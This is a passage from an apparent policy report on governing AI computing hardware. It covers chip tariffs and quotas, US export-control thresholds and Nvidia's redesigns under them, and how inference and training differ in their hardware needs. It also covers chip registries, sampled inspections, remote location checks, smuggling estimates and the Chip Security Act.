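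The tariff is in effect a charge on chip-hours, so it falls more heavily on work that uses chips inefficiently. Answering users' requests at 10% of rated speed would incur about four times as much tariff per operation as training. A chip tax would therefore do roughly the opposite of what a government wanted if it aimed to slow the development of new models without affecting services to users.

### Chips that a platform makes for itself

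Google can expand its search engine without buying finished accelerators from Nvidia or any other seller. It designs its TPUs with partners, has TSMC make them, and installs them directly in its own data centres. Amazon and Meta also have their own chips, called Trainium and MTIA. A tax or quota on accelerators offered for sale would not cover any of these chips.

The size of the gap depends on what triggers the rule. TSMC makes Google's TPUs, so a licence requirement or quota on fabrication would cover them. A sufficiently broad tariff would also cover TPUs that enter the United States from Taiwan, even if no one had sold them. A rule on sales could define a foundry's delivery to its customer as a sale. The 2025 foundry rule does something similar, since it applies mainly when a foundry ships chips to a designer or a packaging company. But a rule written only for sales like Nvidia's would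 not limit the growth of Google, the largest search company.

Such a rule could even help Google against its competitors. Companies that rely on Nvidia would have to cut back, while Google could keep ordering TPUs up to the limits of TSMC's capacity. The rule would still affect Google somewhat, because it also runs Nvidia GPUs in its data centres (Google, 2025).

For most of the TPU's history, Google kept the hardware and outsiders could only rent it through the company's cloud business. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* reports that Google began delivering TPU systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet's finance chief expected the vast majority of revenue from existing agreements to arrive in 2027.

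Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told investors that the company had more than 100 significant TPU customers by October. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that these customers start on Google's cloud and that some can now have the systems in their own buildings. Google also has agreements with Oracle and the infrastructure company Crux AI to offer TPUs. Kurian called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to the cloud business's growth in the third quarter, when its revenue reached $30.7 billion. Google's cloud platform still brought in the vast majority of that revenue.

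The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects much larger sales. In August it forecast that Google would sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. The 2027 figure is about as much power as 2.5 million H100s need. Anthropic is one of the buyers, and Google also supplies a cloud computing joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone.

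Google will probably still keep a great many TPUs. In December 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast about five million in 2027 and seven million in 2028, mostly for Google's own use and its cloud customers (Fortune, 2025). The forecasts are months apart and use different units, so they do not give a reliable share for outside sales, but it could be substantial by 2027.

A rule on sales would therefore cover more of Google's chips than it would have in 2025, but it would still not cover the TPUs that Google rents out. If a quota stopped Google from selling some of its chips, it could use them in its own data centres for search or research, or rent them to the customers who would have bought them.

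### New chips and the chips already installed

Rules on making and selling chips affect only the supply of new chips, and those already in data centres keep working. How soon a limit matters therefore depends on how large the new supply is compared with the existing stock.

Epoch AI's count from July 2026 allows a rough estimate of how much of the world's AI computing is new. If 12 million H100-equivalents were about 27% of the deployed total, that total was about 44 million. Li found that rated computing speed had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock a year earlier would have been about 17 million H100-equivalents, so companies had since added about 27 million, and more than 60% of the world's AI computing was less than a year old. Retirements are small enough to ignore because a stock growing this fast contains few old chips.

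Suppose a government could halve worldwide chip sales from that point. That could mean limiting sales each year to half of what companies would otherwise have bought, or to half of what they bought last year, and the difference between these limits is very large.

| Rule | Stock after one year (million H100-equivalents) | Stock after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, with the stock still growing 2.6-fold a year | 114 | 297 |
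| Sales at half of what they would have been | 79 | 171 |
| Sales fixed at half of last year's amount | 58 | 71 |
| No new sales | 44 | 44 |

Under the looser version, the stock would be 10% below its unrestricted level after about three months, 25% below after nine months and 31% below after a year. It would still have grown by 80% that year, and would reach 114 million about six months late. Even if the rule lasted indefinitely, the delay would never exceed about nine months. The stock would approach half its unrestricted level, and a stock growing 2.6-fold a year doubles in about nine months.

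Fixing sales at half of last year's amount is far stricter. The stock would be half its unrestricted size after one year, and it would take more than five years to reach 114 million. To have a lasting effect, a quota would therefore need to set a fixed quantity of computing power. The quota on H200 sales to China is not fixed, since it rises whenever American purchases of equivalent chips rise.

These figures assume that the recent growth rate would otherwise continue, which it may not. If the stock were growing by only 50% a year, the looser rule would leave it 17% smaller after one year, but the eventual delay would be longer, up to 20 months. The calculation also counts only rated speed. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year that Li measured, so each unit of rated speed did about 1.8 times as much useful work by the end of that year. If that improvement continued, the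 world could run more than three times as many agents after a year of halved sales as it could at the start.

In practice a limit would take longer to have any effect. Making and packaging an advanced chip takes months, so a quota on new wafers would not reduce deliveries at first. Governments also often let existing orders through. The 2025 foundry rule, for example, exempted shipments already on their way when companies had to start complying, if they arrived within about a month. Buyers who expect a rule will stockpile unless it comes with little warning, as with the 2026 tariff, which took effect the day after the president signed it.

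A yearly tax on the chips a company holds would cover existing chips as well as new ones. Unlike a tax at the border or the factory, it would require a reliable record of who owns which chips.

### What a limit on supply leaves to the owner

Supply rules have advantages. The government deals with a few foundries, memory makers and sellers instead of thousands of data centres and cloud customers. The reports contain names, model numbers and quantities, so officials do not need to see anyone's search queries or a lab's research. Like a firm-wide limit, a cut in supply would restrict research on small models.

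But, as with a cap on a firm's total computing, the owner chooses what to cut. A search company would probably protect its search engine, which earns money from advertising, and delay some AI research. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so if it stopped serving users, it could almost double the computing it uses for research without new chips.

The exemptions in the 2026 tariff are meant to favor some uses of chips over others at the border. An H200 imported for research and development or for a public agency avoids the tariff, and the proclamation lets the Commerce Secretary require importers to certify the intended use. But a certificate records what the importer plans when the chip arrives. The chip could be used for something else the following week, and customs officers would have no way of knowing.

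## How a rule defines which chips it covers

A rule can cover only chips with certain technical properties, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Officials can look these properties up on a datasheet or test for them in a laboratory. US export controls have worked this way since 2022. If training models and serving users needed different kinds of chip, a government could use such a rule to slow one without slowing the other.

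### How US export controls measure a chip

US export controls classify AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The formula for TPP is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip could in theory perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Datasheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. TPP is therefore the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a chip has a TPP of 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the exporter must use the highest value.

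Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the die in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The area includes only dies with modern, non-planar transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap dies with older, planar transistors to the package.

A data-centre chip can fall into one of two tiers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
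| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Upper-tier chips face the strictest licensing. Under the US system set up in 2023, companies could often export lower-tier chips to China after notifying the government and waiting 25 days for objections. A November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the list of countries for which a licence is needed, but it still uses these tiers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

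The density test is meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. If a designer divided an H100 into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,980, which is below a limit of 2,400, but its density would be as high as the H100's and would put it in the upper tier. If the designer made ten chips instead, each would have a TPP of about 1,580 and would escape both tiers. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which costs money and wastes some of the chips' speed.

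### Four chips worked through

The table applies the formulas to three Nvidia data-centre chips and a gaming card, the RTX 4090. Nvidia designed the H20 for China.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4.8 |
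| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| RTX 4090 | 661 | 5,288 | 609 | 8.7 | 1.0 |

The H100, H200 and RTX 4090 are all fast enough for the upper tier. The H20 is in neither tier, because its TPP is below 2,400 and its density below 3.2.

A chip's datasheet can list a higher speed than the one export rules use. Nvidia lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice the figure in the table. The higher number assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Export rules use the speed without sparsity. With the higher figure, the H200's TPP would be about 31,700, and the chip would not have qualified for the more lenient treatment it received in January 2026.

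TPP and performance density don't reflect a chip's memory or how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The H200 and H100 have identical scores on both measures, although the H200's memory is 43% faster. The gaming card has more than twice the H20's TPP, but the H20 has four times the memory, four times the memory bandwidth, and fast links to other chips, which the gaming card lacks. Most companies running a large AI service would rather have the H20.

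### Data-centre chips and gaming cards

A chip not designed or marketed for data centres is outside both tiers if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security added this exclusion in 2023 so that the controls would not cover more and more consumer chips as those chips got faster.

A gaming card with a total processing performance (TPP) above 4,800 is in the upper tier but gets easier treatment than a data-centre chip. The 2023 rules let exporters ship such cards to China under a licence exception if they had a written purchase order, notified the US government first and did not sell to military users. The RTX 4090 was just fast enough to need this exception. Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

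How a company markets a chip can therefore matter more than how fast it is. Nvidia uses the same die design in the RTX 4090 D and in the L20, a data-centre card for China. If Nvidia had sold the RTX 4090 D for data centres, its density of 7.7 would have put it in the upper tier, but as a gaming card it is not in that tier. Nvidia had to slow the L20 to a TPP of about 1,900 to keep it out of both tiers.

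A buyer could fill a data centre with gaming cards, but they would be poor at training large models because they have little memory and no fast links. The exclusion therefore probably weakens the rule less than the cards' TPP suggests. However, the exclusion still depends on the maker's intentions, which are harder to check than a chip's speed. In 2023 the agency asked the public how to define these chips more precisely.

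### The 2022 limits and the chips that Nvidia redesigned

The first version of the controls, in October 2022, applied to a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on an early form of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). Nvidia's A100, which OpenAI probably used to train GPT-4, was just over the first limit, at 4,992, and exactly at the second.

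Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800, an H100 modified in the same way. Both still did AI arithmetic at full speed, so Chinese companies could legally buy a chip whose TPP was more than three times the limit.

Slower links were a modest handicap because engineers can keep chips calculating while data is in transit, which hides much of the delay. By October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) had concluded that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to chips that were. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s.

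The agency's 2023 revision dropped the link-speed test and added performance density. The A800 and H800 were now in the upper tier. But Chiao (2023) pointed out in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* that the revision set no limit on links or memory, so it still allowed chips with slow arithmetic but fast links and memory.

Nvidia had samples of three such chips before the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* gives their speeds, from which one can calculate how closely each fits the rule:

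- The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400.
- The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.14, just under the limit of 3.2.
- The L2 has a TPP of 1,544, just under the limit of 1,600.

Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations* attributes the L20's design to the TPP limit of 4,800, but the card's TPP is far below that, so the limit on performance density was more likely the constraint.

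The density rule also affected how Nvidia built the H20. A small die would have been cheaper to make, but at the H20's speed any die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded the density limit. So Nvidia used the H100's large die and disabled most of its arithmetic capacity. It kept the links at 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice as fast as the A800's, and gave the chip faster memory than the original H100. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* estimated that one of the new chips would run language models over 20% faster than the H100.

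In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth. The letter let officials restrict the H20 without rewriting the thresholds. That summer they agreed to license sales.

### The January 2026 rule

The case-by-case review of exports to China that began in January 2026 covers some chips that are much faster than the H20. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), a chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The limits appear to have been set to fit the AMD chip, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Officials still presume that they will refuse chips that exceed these limits, such as Nvidia's B200, which has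 a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second.

The new policy reversed much of the 2023 revision. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H800, which Chinese companies had lost access to just over two years earlier. Tang and Tran describe the H200 as roughly six times as powerful as the H20 and well suited to large-scale training and inference.

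The 2026 rule makes redesign harder. Applicants must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent laboratory tests a sample from each batch. The 50% quota also makes redesign harder because it depends on American sales of the same product, so a chip made only for China would have a quota of zero.

### What the redesigns show about fixed thresholds

Each time the United States published exact limits, Nvidia designed chips that fell just outside them. Slowing the links between chips was enough to avoid the 2022 rule, so Nvidia kept full arithmetic speed. After the 2023 rule, it reduced arithmetic speed but kept fast memory and links. Companies can design around any rule with published numbers, but without those numbers they would be unsure what they may sell.

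The 2023 limits still made training harder for Chinese labs. Nvidia's H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so a lab would need almost seven H20s to match one H100 in training. The 2022 limits achieved much less because they restricted a property that engineers could work around. A threshold seems to work best when it restricts the property that buyers most need and can't easily replace.

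Thresholds also become outdated as chips improve. A TPP of 4,800 indicated a leading data-centre chip in 2022, but two years later Nvidia's best gaming card was well above it. The case-by-case limit of 2026 is more than four times as high. A government that wanted to regulate domestic chips by class would likewise have to raise the limit regularly or cover more ordinary products each year.

### Why writing text needs different hardware from training

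A language model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* explains that prefill resembles training but decode is very different.

 That 2026 paper describes decode as limited by memory, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for every token.

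A model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, takes up 70 gigabytes of memory. To write one token for one user, an H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read the parameters and only 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. An H20 does the arithmetic more slowly, in about 0.5 milliseconds, but reads the parameters in 17.5 milliseconds. It therefore writes about 20% faster than the H100, which fits SemiAnalysis's estimate and explains why people called the H20 an inference chip.

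In prefill, the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every token in the prompt. *FengHuang* (2025) found that the model Qwen3 moved roughly 100 times as much data per operation in decode as in prefill. Training also processes many tokens at once, so arithmetic speed usually limits it. The chips in a training run must keep exchanging updates to the model's parameters, so link speed matters too.

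The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users together, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for every user's next token. In the example, the H20 stays ahead up to about 44 users, but at 250 users the H100 would be more than five times as fast. *SPAD* (2025) similarly found that large batches make decode depend more on arithmetic.

The example leaves out the key-value cache, the stored results from each user's conversation. Chips must read this cache separately for each user, so serving more users at once doesn't reduce the reading needed for each one. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that this part of decode depends on memory bandwidth whatever the batch size. Reasoning models, which write a lot of text before they answer, also spend a larger share of their time in decode, according to *Understanding Inference Scaling for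 LLMs* (2026).

### What inference chips can also do

Inference chips can still train a model if the owner has enough of them. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 50,000 H20s would perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 39 days. Around 7,500 H100s would take the same time. The H20s would cost far more to buy and run, but a well-funded lab with no better option could use them.

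Labs also run inference during training, because a model that learns by practising has to generate attempts at tasks. A chip that generates text quickly is therefore useful for developing models as well as serving them.

Companies have had little reason to make chips that can only do inference. As of January 2026, none had designed a GPU or TPU solely for running language models, and earlier inference versions of these chips were mostly smaller training systems. That could change, because operators often run prefill and decode on separate servers. *SPAD* proposes a different chip for each phase. But a prefill chip would be good at much of the arithmetic that training needs, so only the decode chip would be easy to distinguish from a training chip.

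### Whether a class rule could restrict training and spare search

A rule modelled on the 2023 limits would restrict arithmetic speed but not memory. It would slow training a lot but have little effect on a chatbot that writes long answers to short questions.

Search is a harder case because an AI search engine reads much more than it writes. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model reads 10,000 tokens of web pages and writes a 200-token summary. At rated speed, the reading takes an H100 about 0.7 seconds and an H20 about 4.7 seconds. Serving many users at once reduces the chip time needed to write each summary but does little to reduce the time needed for reading. A busy search company limited to H20s would therefore need several times as many chips as one with H100s, almost the same ratio as for a lab training a model.

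Limiting memory bandwidth instead would mainly slow the writing of text, which this rule is meant to avoid. The January 2026 rule limits both properties, so it is not designed to spare inference.

A more promising idea is to limit how many chips can work together. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on exempting chips that could communicate quickly only within a fixed set of, for example, 256 accelerators. Data transfer into the set, out of it, or both would be capped at 1 gigabyte per second. The chips might identify each other with cryptographic signatures, using keys held in tamper-proof hardware.

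Such a set could answer search queries normally, because questions and answers contain little data (a few kilobytes for a 1,000-word answer). Training a large model would be very slow, since a set of 256 H100s running at 40% of rated speed would need about three years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Spreading the work over many sets would require sending updates through the slow connection, where one full exchange of 16-bit updates for the 70-billion-parameter model would take at least 140 seconds.

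Developers could respond with training methods that exchange updates less often, and the limit would not stop small experiments or the use of many sets of chips to write practice attempts for a model. Someone would also have to design the chips and show that owners could not remove the restriction. Still, the limit would separate large training runs from search much better than any limit on speed. It would apply only to new chips, and a platform such as Google would have to buy or build restricted chips for search that it could not later move to training.

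## Keeping track of chips after they are sold

A company that has bought a chip can resell it, move it to another country or scrap it, and governments will often learn of this only if someone investigates. A chip registry is meant to keep governments informed of these changes.

### What a registry records

The registry would work much like the car registers most countries keep. The table shows what companies would report at each stage of a chip's life.

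| Event | Who reports | What goes into the registry | How an inspector can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip maker and packaging company | Serial number, model, and any key the chip uses to sign messages | Compare with the foundry's production records |
| Sale | Seller and buyer, separately | Owner, date and delivery address | Compare the two reports with each other and with customs records |
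| Installation or move | Owner | Data centre and server | Visit the site, or test the location remotely |
| Resale | Old and new owner, separately | New owner, date and address | Compare the two reports and visit the new site |
| Scrapping | Owner and recycler | Date, reason and proof of destruction | Examine the remains |

The seller and the buyer both report each sale so that officials can compare their accounts. If the seller reports delivering 5,000 chips and the buyer confirms only 4,000, officials can ask about the 1,000 serial numbers that the buyer did not confirm.

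Officials need to track the scrapping of chips as carefully as their sale. If owners retired 2% of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips each year, that would be 400,000 chips. This is nearly as many as the 466,000 that smugglers moved into China in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to the middle estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). If an owner could remove a chip from the registry just by filling in a form, officials could lose track of many working chips.

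In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis studied a possible American chip registry and proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security run it. Registering new chips looked easy because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, so the agency would deal with only two or three sellers. That count leaves out chips such as Google's TPUs, so a registry that started with the chips foundries make would be more complete.

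Tracking later sales is harder. American organisations already have to report some transfers of military technology, but there is no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. The United States would have to extend its "direct product" rules and threaten to cut off companies that failed to report. Convergence Analysis expected American allies to object.

### How inspectors test the registry

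Inspectors pick serial numbers from the registry at random and ask the owners to produce those chips. They read the number from each chip and compare it with the entry. If a share *m* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors check *n* of them:

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − m)^n

If 1% of chips are missing, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The chance that all 300 are accounted for is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

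| Share of registered chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the registry hardly matters. Three hundred checks are about as informative for 20 million chips as for 100,000.

However, sampling saves inspectors much less travel than work inside each building, because the formula assumes that they can pick any chip at any site. Suppose an operator has registered 1,000 chips at each of 100 sites, and the missing 1% are all the chips at one site. To check 300 random serial numbers, inspectors would have to visit about 95 of the sites. If they saved time by visiting three random sites and checking 100 chips at each, they would have only a 3% chance of finding the empty one.

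Inspections also work better when they are a surprise. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would make exporters guard against smuggling, lists "periodic" audits as one option. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it, and that nuclear inspectors make random visits as well as scheduled ones. Rehman has no legal background, but the point seems right, since the formula works only if the owner can't predict which chips the inspectors will pick.

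Inspectors should also pick some chips in the building and look them up in the registry, because checking only registered numbers will never reveal an unregistered chip.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A remote check can cover far more chips than inspectors can visit. It works on chips that hold a secret signing key:

1. The chip maker stores the secret key inside the chip and gives the registry a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature.
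2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

The random number is new each time, so a recording of an old answer is useless. The time gives a maximum distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. A 10-millisecond round trip leaves at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. Radio signals and laser beams travel through open air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre, so a cautious regulator would allow for 1,500 km.

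A chip's owner can delay its reply, which makes the chip look further away than it is, but can't make it look closer, because the reply can't travel faster than light.

How useful this is depends on geography. Mainland China is roughly 2,200 km from Singapore at its nearest point, so an answer that reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't have come from the mainland. Taipei is less than 200 km from the mainland coast, so a server there would need an answer within one or two milliseconds to rule out the mainland, which is hard to get reliably over ordinary networks.

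A successful check proves that something holding the chip's secret key was near the server at that moment, so the check is only as reliable as the protection of the key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves signs an inspector can find, but need not be impossible to break into. Nuclear inspectors work to roughly the same standard.

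A failed check proves much less, because the chip may be broken, switched off or on a network with no internet connection. If 2% of a million chips failed to answer, officials would have 20,000 chips to ask about, most of them probably still in place. But they could send inspectors to those chips first, which is far more efficient than choosing from the whole million.

### How many chips go missing

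Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling, the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, combines two calculations.

One estimate starts with allegations, in court cases and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, that roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, though the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. That assumption is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

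The other calculation starts with sellers inside China. It multiplies the number of vendors, which Epoch AI put at 38 to 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. With an allowance for chips that bypass these vendors, the estimate is about 700,000 chips. Combining the two calculations gives the final range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Other estimates are similar. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called these data patchy and likely unreliable. Overall, it estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Their agreement is weaker evidence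 than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

A registry could replace much of this guesswork with measurement. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the loss is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, with a range of about 1.3% to 7%. If every chip were registered and inspectors could visit any site, they could measure a 3% loss to within one percentage point with around 1,100 random checks.

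### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged smuggling in Epoch AI's list. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

Between 2023 and late 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. About 50,000, or 37% of the imports, were missing. Ten random checks against the import records would have had a 99% chance of revealing the gap. Nobody has proved where the missing chips went, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

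Megaspeed is now at the centre of a federal export-control investigation. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compares two written statements by Nvidia's chief executive and shows that he became more cautious about Megaspeed in December 2026. On 1 December, Huang told House investigators that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. For the Senate hearing on 3 December, he wrote only that he "did not believe" it was doing so, and that Nvidia was looking into recent reports.

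At the hearing, Huang said he believed that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). He said the smuggling occurred after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers, and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

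What Nvidia knew is still disputed. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia about Megaspeed. A registry would make such disputes easier to settle, because the company and the government would both have a dated record of the gap.

### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December.

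A US defence bill would introduce new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). It would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December, and the House could vote on it the same week.

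The most detailed recent version of the tracking rules is the one that the Act's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the defence bill in June. The final wording may differ. Within a year of the law's passage, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that companies export or transfer abroad. It could choose from several kinds:

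- regular audits at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
- regular statements from a reliable company, usually American, that keeps the chips under its own secure control and can account for all of them;
- location checks with signed messages and timing;
- anything else that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

The second option would suit Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run their own data centres abroad. A foreign cloud company like Megaspeed would more likely face audits or location checks.

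Commerce could also choose to keep a registry of each chip's location and current end user, and require companies to supply the information. The registry would be of little use for limiting how much computing power American firms use at home, because companies would have to supply information only about exported chips. Rehman thinks the registry should be compulsory, partly because a future AI treaty could rely on it.

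The June text is weaker than the one the committee approved in March. The March text required companies to tell Commerce when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, while the June text says only that the final rule "may" include such a duty. The timetable is also longer. Rehman notes that the 2025 bill allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms and that stronger ones might now take about four years, which would be late 2030 if the law passed in December 2026.

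In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the Bureau of Industry and Security to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees to carry out the act. The total cost would be $12 million through 2031, about a quarter of one percent of what Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware was worth. The employees would write the rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. That leaves few people to visit data centres on several continents, so the scheme would probably depend on companies' own audits and on remote checks.

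### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia already has software that does some of this tracking. Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and its data could indicate which country a chip is in. Huang told the Senate that it helps to detect and prevent smuggling, but conceded that not every customer or country would accept it. Because the tool is voluntary, the buyers of greatest concern are the least likely to use it.

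The software weakens the argument that tracking is impractical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who backs the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

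### Objections and replies

The Congressional Budget Office expects the cost to private companies to stay below $214 million a year. That figure covers only companies that would have to supply information without needing a licence. It excludes the cost of the security mechanisms themselves, because conditions on an export licence don't legally count as a mandate. Location software should be cheap for each chip, but frequent audits could cost a lot more.

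Any software that reports from inside a data centre gives attackers a new target. Customers may also fear that the US government could use it to shut down their chips. The June text directs Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops stronger mechanisms. It also clarifies that the law does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or anything else that would hinder the chip or seriously weaken its security. This offers some reassurance, but it does not ban kill switches. A simple location check only has to sign a number and send it back, so outside experts could examine the code.

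**Surveillance.** A worldwide registry would let the United States see how much computing power foreign companies and governments have. Convergence Analysis saw this as a benefit for American policy, but other countries might not. Under the June text, Commerce would explain how the rules would work in countries with strict data laws. Timing checks are less intrusive than the registry, since they reveal only that a chip is within several hundred kilometres of a server. An international body could keep the registry instead, though the United States might then lose some control over enforcement.

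Buyers who dislike tracking could turn to Chinese suppliers, which would cost American firms sales and leave the United States knowing less about where computing power is. The June text would have Commerce assess foreign competition every year and let it waive the rules if they burden American companies too much. Chinese factories can't yet meet demand at home, so for now this objection is probably stronger as a warning about the 2030s than as a reason not to start tracking chips.

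Many older chips have no well-protected signing key, and the June text does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware. Tracking these chips would require audits or statements from their owners. The rule would also not cover chips exported before it began unless someone moved them again. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and exports grow at the same rate, those earlier chips would still provide 38% of the exported computing power one year after the rule began, and 15% after two.

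### Where a chip is and what it is doing

Even a perfect registry would not show what each chip is used for. The entry for a TPU in one of Google's data centres would be the same whether the chip was answering search queries or training a new model. The signed message would also be the same, because signing a number takes a tiny fraction of a second and does not depend on the chip's other work.

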